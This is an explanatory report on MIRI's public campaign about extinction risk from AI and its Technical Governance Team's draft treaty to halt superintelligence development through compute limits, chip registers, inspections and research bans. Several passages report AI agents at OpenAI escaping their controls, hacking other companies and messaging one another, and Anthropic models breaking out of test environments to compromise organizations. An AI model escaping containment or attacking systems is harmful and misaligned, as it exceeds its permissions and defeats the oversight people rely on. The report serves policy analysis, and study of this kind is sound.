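Millions of people have watched interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had already judged that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and his TED talk "appear to have had a big impact", citing the article's traffic and the questions at the White House. Neither shows how many readers the article convinced, and some may have read it only out of curiosity.

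MIRI has offered little of the before-and-after survey data needed to measure persuasion. In a June 2026 newsletter, it wrote that a talk by Soares at Harvard "made waves", according to a survey of the audience's views on existential risk before and after the event, but it gave no figures. Even a large change would be weak evidence about the public, because people who attend an evening talk about a book have chosen to be there, and a survey that night cannot show whether they still agree a month later.

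Duleba acknowledged in 2024 that the effects of op-eds, podcasts and interviews were hard to measure, and said this was why she was trying all of them. She asked supporters to report what happened when they showed people MIRI's material. At the end of 2025, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked. That is late for a team that had spent two years trying to change minds, and it makes the critics' complaint about missing evidence harder to dismiss.

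Policymakers are the most important audience for the plan, and the evidence about them comes mainly from MIRI. In December 2025, it reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. It did not name the members, and politicians are often polite to visitors. MIRI also said it did not yet know how much would turn into action. At least one sign was public, when Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

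It was unclear for much of that year whether the book had changed the wider conversation. MIRI had written in December that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. Yet in 2026 *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a Canadian podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Both claims are impressions, but the second came from people interested enough to invite him.

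### The fall of 2026

The silence ended in early September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His post, the one Hubinger answered, drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), and Hubinger's reply drew another 41 million. A view on X may mean only that someone scrolled past. By comparison, MIRI counted the audience for all its authors' interviews in millions.

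*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of attention in the days that followed, which the heads of the leading AI companies added to by calling for a slowdown. *TIME*, which had published Yudkowsky's appeal for a ban in 2023, ran a cover story. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described an industry that was growing alarmed and struggling to turn its warnings into action.

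Newton, a columnist, had the impression that public opinion on AI was also changing quickly, and in only one direction. That impression does not separate fear of extinction from dislike of AI for other reasons, and not everyone who worries about AI supports a halt.

MIRI's message had hardly changed in the meantime, but the news about AI had. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped their controls and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thought the Hugging Face attack and AI breakthroughs in mathematics had dried the ground, so that a researcher's resignation over safety, normally a minor story, set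 it alight.

Hubinger's case supports this. He had posted similar warnings for years, as Newton notes, without anything like the same response. His message had changed little by the time it reached tens of millions of people, so most of the difference must lie in the circumstances. The incidents also let people see AI systems misbehave without having to trust MIRI's theory, which was part of what Duleba had left to makers of demos.

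MIRI opened its fall newsletter, "Meeting the moment", by declaring that the global conversation on AI had started. It did not claim credit for this, but pointed to Coxon's resignation, the rogue AI incidents, and calls from AI company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

MIRI may still deserve some credit. Newton called existential risk a former "fringe obsession" of the Bay Area rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and even Mechanize treats Yudkowsky as the central figure in AI safety. Hubinger had worked at MIRI. But the clearest of these links date from MIRI's years as a research institute, before it had much of a communications team. They are much better evidence that MIRI helped create the worry about existential risk inside the labs than that its 2024 strategy spread that worry to the public.

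The new team's best opportunity may have come after Coxon raised the alarm. The headline on Forlini's (2026) report, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for not saying what anyone should do about it. MIRI was already proposing an international halt, and had a book, a website and a draft treaty to explain it. In Duleba's terms, a huge wave had arrived and the rocks were in place. Visits to MIRI's websites and sales of the book that month would be the best available test of whether newly worried people went looking for these materials.

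## What did the Technical Governance Team work out about halting AI development?

The Technical Governance Team set out to determine exactly what a government joining MIRI's proposed halt would need to forbid, and how that government could tell whether a rival had stopped too. In April 2024, MIRI also planned nearer-term work for the team, such as advising policymakers and finding the limits of responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models grow more capable.

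### Two papers from late 2024

Aaron Scher, a researcher on the team, and Lisa Thiergart surveyed ways for countries to check on each other in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher noted that the same methods could help enforce domestic rules. Many of the best technical tools, such as chips that securely report how their owners use them, did not exist yet. But they found that inspectors with enough access to data centers could often substitute for these tools, so verification depended largely on how much intrusion governments would accept from one another.

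The team's other paper, by Peter Barnett and Thiergart, was about evaluations, the tests that developers run to see whether a model has dangerous abilities. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't rule one out, because someone may later find a better way to elicit it. Tests are also a poor guide to what the next model will do. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations were useful but should not be the main safeguard. If they are right, governments can't safely wait for a test to reveal danger before halting development.

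### Four ways governments might respond

In May 2025 Barnett and Scher published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, built around four scenarios. They favored the one in which governments first build an off switch and later use it to halt frontier AI. They thought the other three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

In one scenario, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence first and then controls AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher objected that the project could lose control of its own AI, and that rivals might go to war to stop it. Light-touch regulation, which is close to the current situation, would leave safety and security to companies racing each other, and dangerous models could spread to people who would misuse them. In the last scenario, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. This might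 slow progress for a while, but it could break down or escalate, since each country would have to see what the others were doing and judge when to strike. The team had already examined one such proposal in an April 2025 post about the changes the proposal would need for deterrence to work, according to the team's *MIRI TGT Blog*.

The case against the national project and light-touch regulation depends heavily on MIRI's view that alignment will not be ready in time. The case against sabotage does not, but it is a problem for MIRI's own plan, which also relies on the threat of sabotage against countries that refuse to stop.

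### Limits on training

In November 2025, the team turned its favored scenario into a draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents, mostly from arms control. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. A technical body would do the daily work under an executive council, which would at first have only those two countries as members.

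The team would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They proposed limiting training compute instead, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Compute used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
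| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The limit on further training is stricter because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not take them back but could try to prevent large improvements. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

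DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is three times the agreement's upper limit, so a new run of the same size would be banned. For a smaller run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the developer would have to give the technical body access to all the code and training data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause the run if the model behaved worryingly. Spending the same 2 × 10²³ FLOP on improving an existing model would break the agreement.

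The developer might try to avoid all this by training in secret on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. Together, these cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that the chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, the smaller run would take about five months, and training a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take about six years.

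### Better algorithms

These limits would weaken as algorithms improved, because developers would need less compute to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, and with less than 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring starts, after a little over five years.

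In December 2025, five weeks after publishing the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team posted an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability might fall 60-fold a year through "catch-up" progress. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take 5 × 10²² FLOP after one year, and the compute needed would drop below the monitoring threshold after about 17 months.

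The higher estimate assumes that AI research continues freely, so it does not predict how fast a halt would erode, but it does imply that compute limits alone would not last long. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. But lower thresholds would require monitoring smaller groups of chips and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubted that this was possible and thought it would be wrong to try.

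Delay causes a similar problem. Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, when existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. On that assumption, stopping new training was enough, and people could keep running the models they had. By late 2026, developers were using their models to help build better ones. A government that adopted the draft now would probably also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder to verify.

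### Finding and watching the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility if it wasn't already in one, and give the technical body a register of the chips. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. That looks feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and it needs a type of machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

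Inspectors would then have to tell training from ordinary use. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave before the agreement came out, Scher (2025) had named the difficulty of telling benign AI activity from dangerous activity as one of the main obstacles. Under the agreement, inspectors could work on site, install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow ordinary use. Where no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

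Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data center with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use, but were unsure about one with 1,000 and expected clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sales records, interviews and whistleblowers would help, and member countries would offer asylum to people who reported violations. The team has continued to work on detecting secret clusters, a weak point of the plan. In April 2026 it posted a study of whether someone could cheat by spreading a training run over many hidden clusters, and in July it published a project on the slow-cable method.

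A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the council approved it by consensus, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council's only initial members are the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other would most want to look. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to the technical body's data, though satellites and spies can't always confirm a suspicion.

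MIRI's other treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is a shorter version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would instead set up an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member country has a vote. The agency's council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected, and can approve a challenge inspection by simple majority. The council could therefore outvote the United States or China, which makes the inspections stronger but gives both countries a reason not to join. The two texts share much of their wording, including the 16-chip limit, which is twice what the book called clearly safe. The paper's commentary refers once to an International Superintelligence Agency, although its agreement does not create one.

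### Banning research

The agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored facilities, or lead to better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Scher and colleagues called research bans "normally a bad idea", but saw no way to avoid one. The threefold estimate was an average, and a single invention can exceed it. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

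Ideas are much easier to hide than data centers, but Scher and colleagues argued that few people could make much use of a forbidden idea. They estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

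This would probably deter companies, which need staff, money and customers. It would do less to stop a handful of people with a new approach that needs only ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues conceded that such projects might escape notice. American courts might also object. Since 1946, US law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested whether this violates free speech.

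Monitoring researchers and computers this closely could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accepted the risk but thought the present course was worse, since whoever first built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might gain unrivaled power. The comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting new surveillance powers for very little benefit.

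### Countries that stay out

According to Scher and colleagues, a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the agreement has to reach everyone. Countries that joined could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't join.

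A country that stayed out of the agreement and tried to build superintelligence would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. They would have to state their purpose in public and stop once the threat had ended. The same would apply to a member that cheated or a country that left. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters.

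Scher and colleagues point to the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a weapons program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Members of the agreement would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed country outside it.

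The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the closest model for the draft agreement, has 191 members but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but by MIRI's reasoning it would not survive one superintelligence, so the draft agreement has to work better than the treaty did. The team's main answer is that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join, and in November 2025 it added separate posts on non-members and on covert projects. That answer is plausible for countries that depend on one of the two powers for chips or trade, but it becomes less so as algorithms improve and a country outside the agreement needs fewer chips.

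### Ending the halt

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want problems such as mass unemployment solved first. A cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring would then take over. All this could take decades.

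Some critics said the plan had no real way to end the pause. Others worried that a 30-year pause might end in a rush of AI development, and preferred to let AI advance slowly throughout. A defender replied that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules, and that governments able to choose a slow approach now could still choose one later.

The council could raise the limits at any time, and it would hold a review every three years. But the conditions are vague, and experts now disagree so much about how hard alignment is that they may never reach a consensus. Every change also needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied. People who share MIRI's fears would see a halt that is hard to lift as a safeguard, but for those who put the risk at a few percent, it could mean giving up the benefits of better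 AI for a very long time.

### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues admitted that "there does not yet exist the political will" for a halt. They thought leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risks that governments accept from nuclear power. But their paper is about how to carry out a halt, and it offers little evidence that such leaders would agree to one.

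They also sketched a more gradual route, as a possibility rather than a recommendation. It starts with a joint US-Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then tell each other in confidence about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, so they are easier to defend than the full agreement. In August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team turned to "warning shots", such as serious AI accidents, as another possible source of political will, with a framework for predicting which ones would lead to an effective response.

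In May 2026 MIRI posted its *Summary*, a short, informal guide to the proposal, whose full text runs to more than fifty pages. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI that July. MIRI's website also covered the second workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings.

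### Contact with governments

The team contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Bourgon testified in Canada. In November 2025 the team also commented on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, calling the bill "an exciting step" toward preventing catastrophe. MIRI put its views to lawmakers and officials in these contacts, but they are not evidence that any law changed as a result.

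In the fall of 2026 Scher wrote a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI. Scher begins by observing that people in policy have only recently learned of the danger from superintelligence. By then, Perrigo (2026) had reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that seek a ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for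 the next Congress.

MIRI had been asking for this kind of ban for years, but that doesn't show that it influenced either bill. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) opens with the OpenAI agents that had escaped onto the internet that summer and quotes their messages to one another. Representative Sherman holding up the book is still the best public sign of MIRI's influence in Congress.

The American bill would also achieve only part of what MIRI wants, because it would not stop Chinese companies. MIRI has therefore compiled a memo, updated in October 2026, of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China wants to engage on global AI governance. The statements are a reason to open talks, but China could want a say in the rules for AI without being willing to stop building it.
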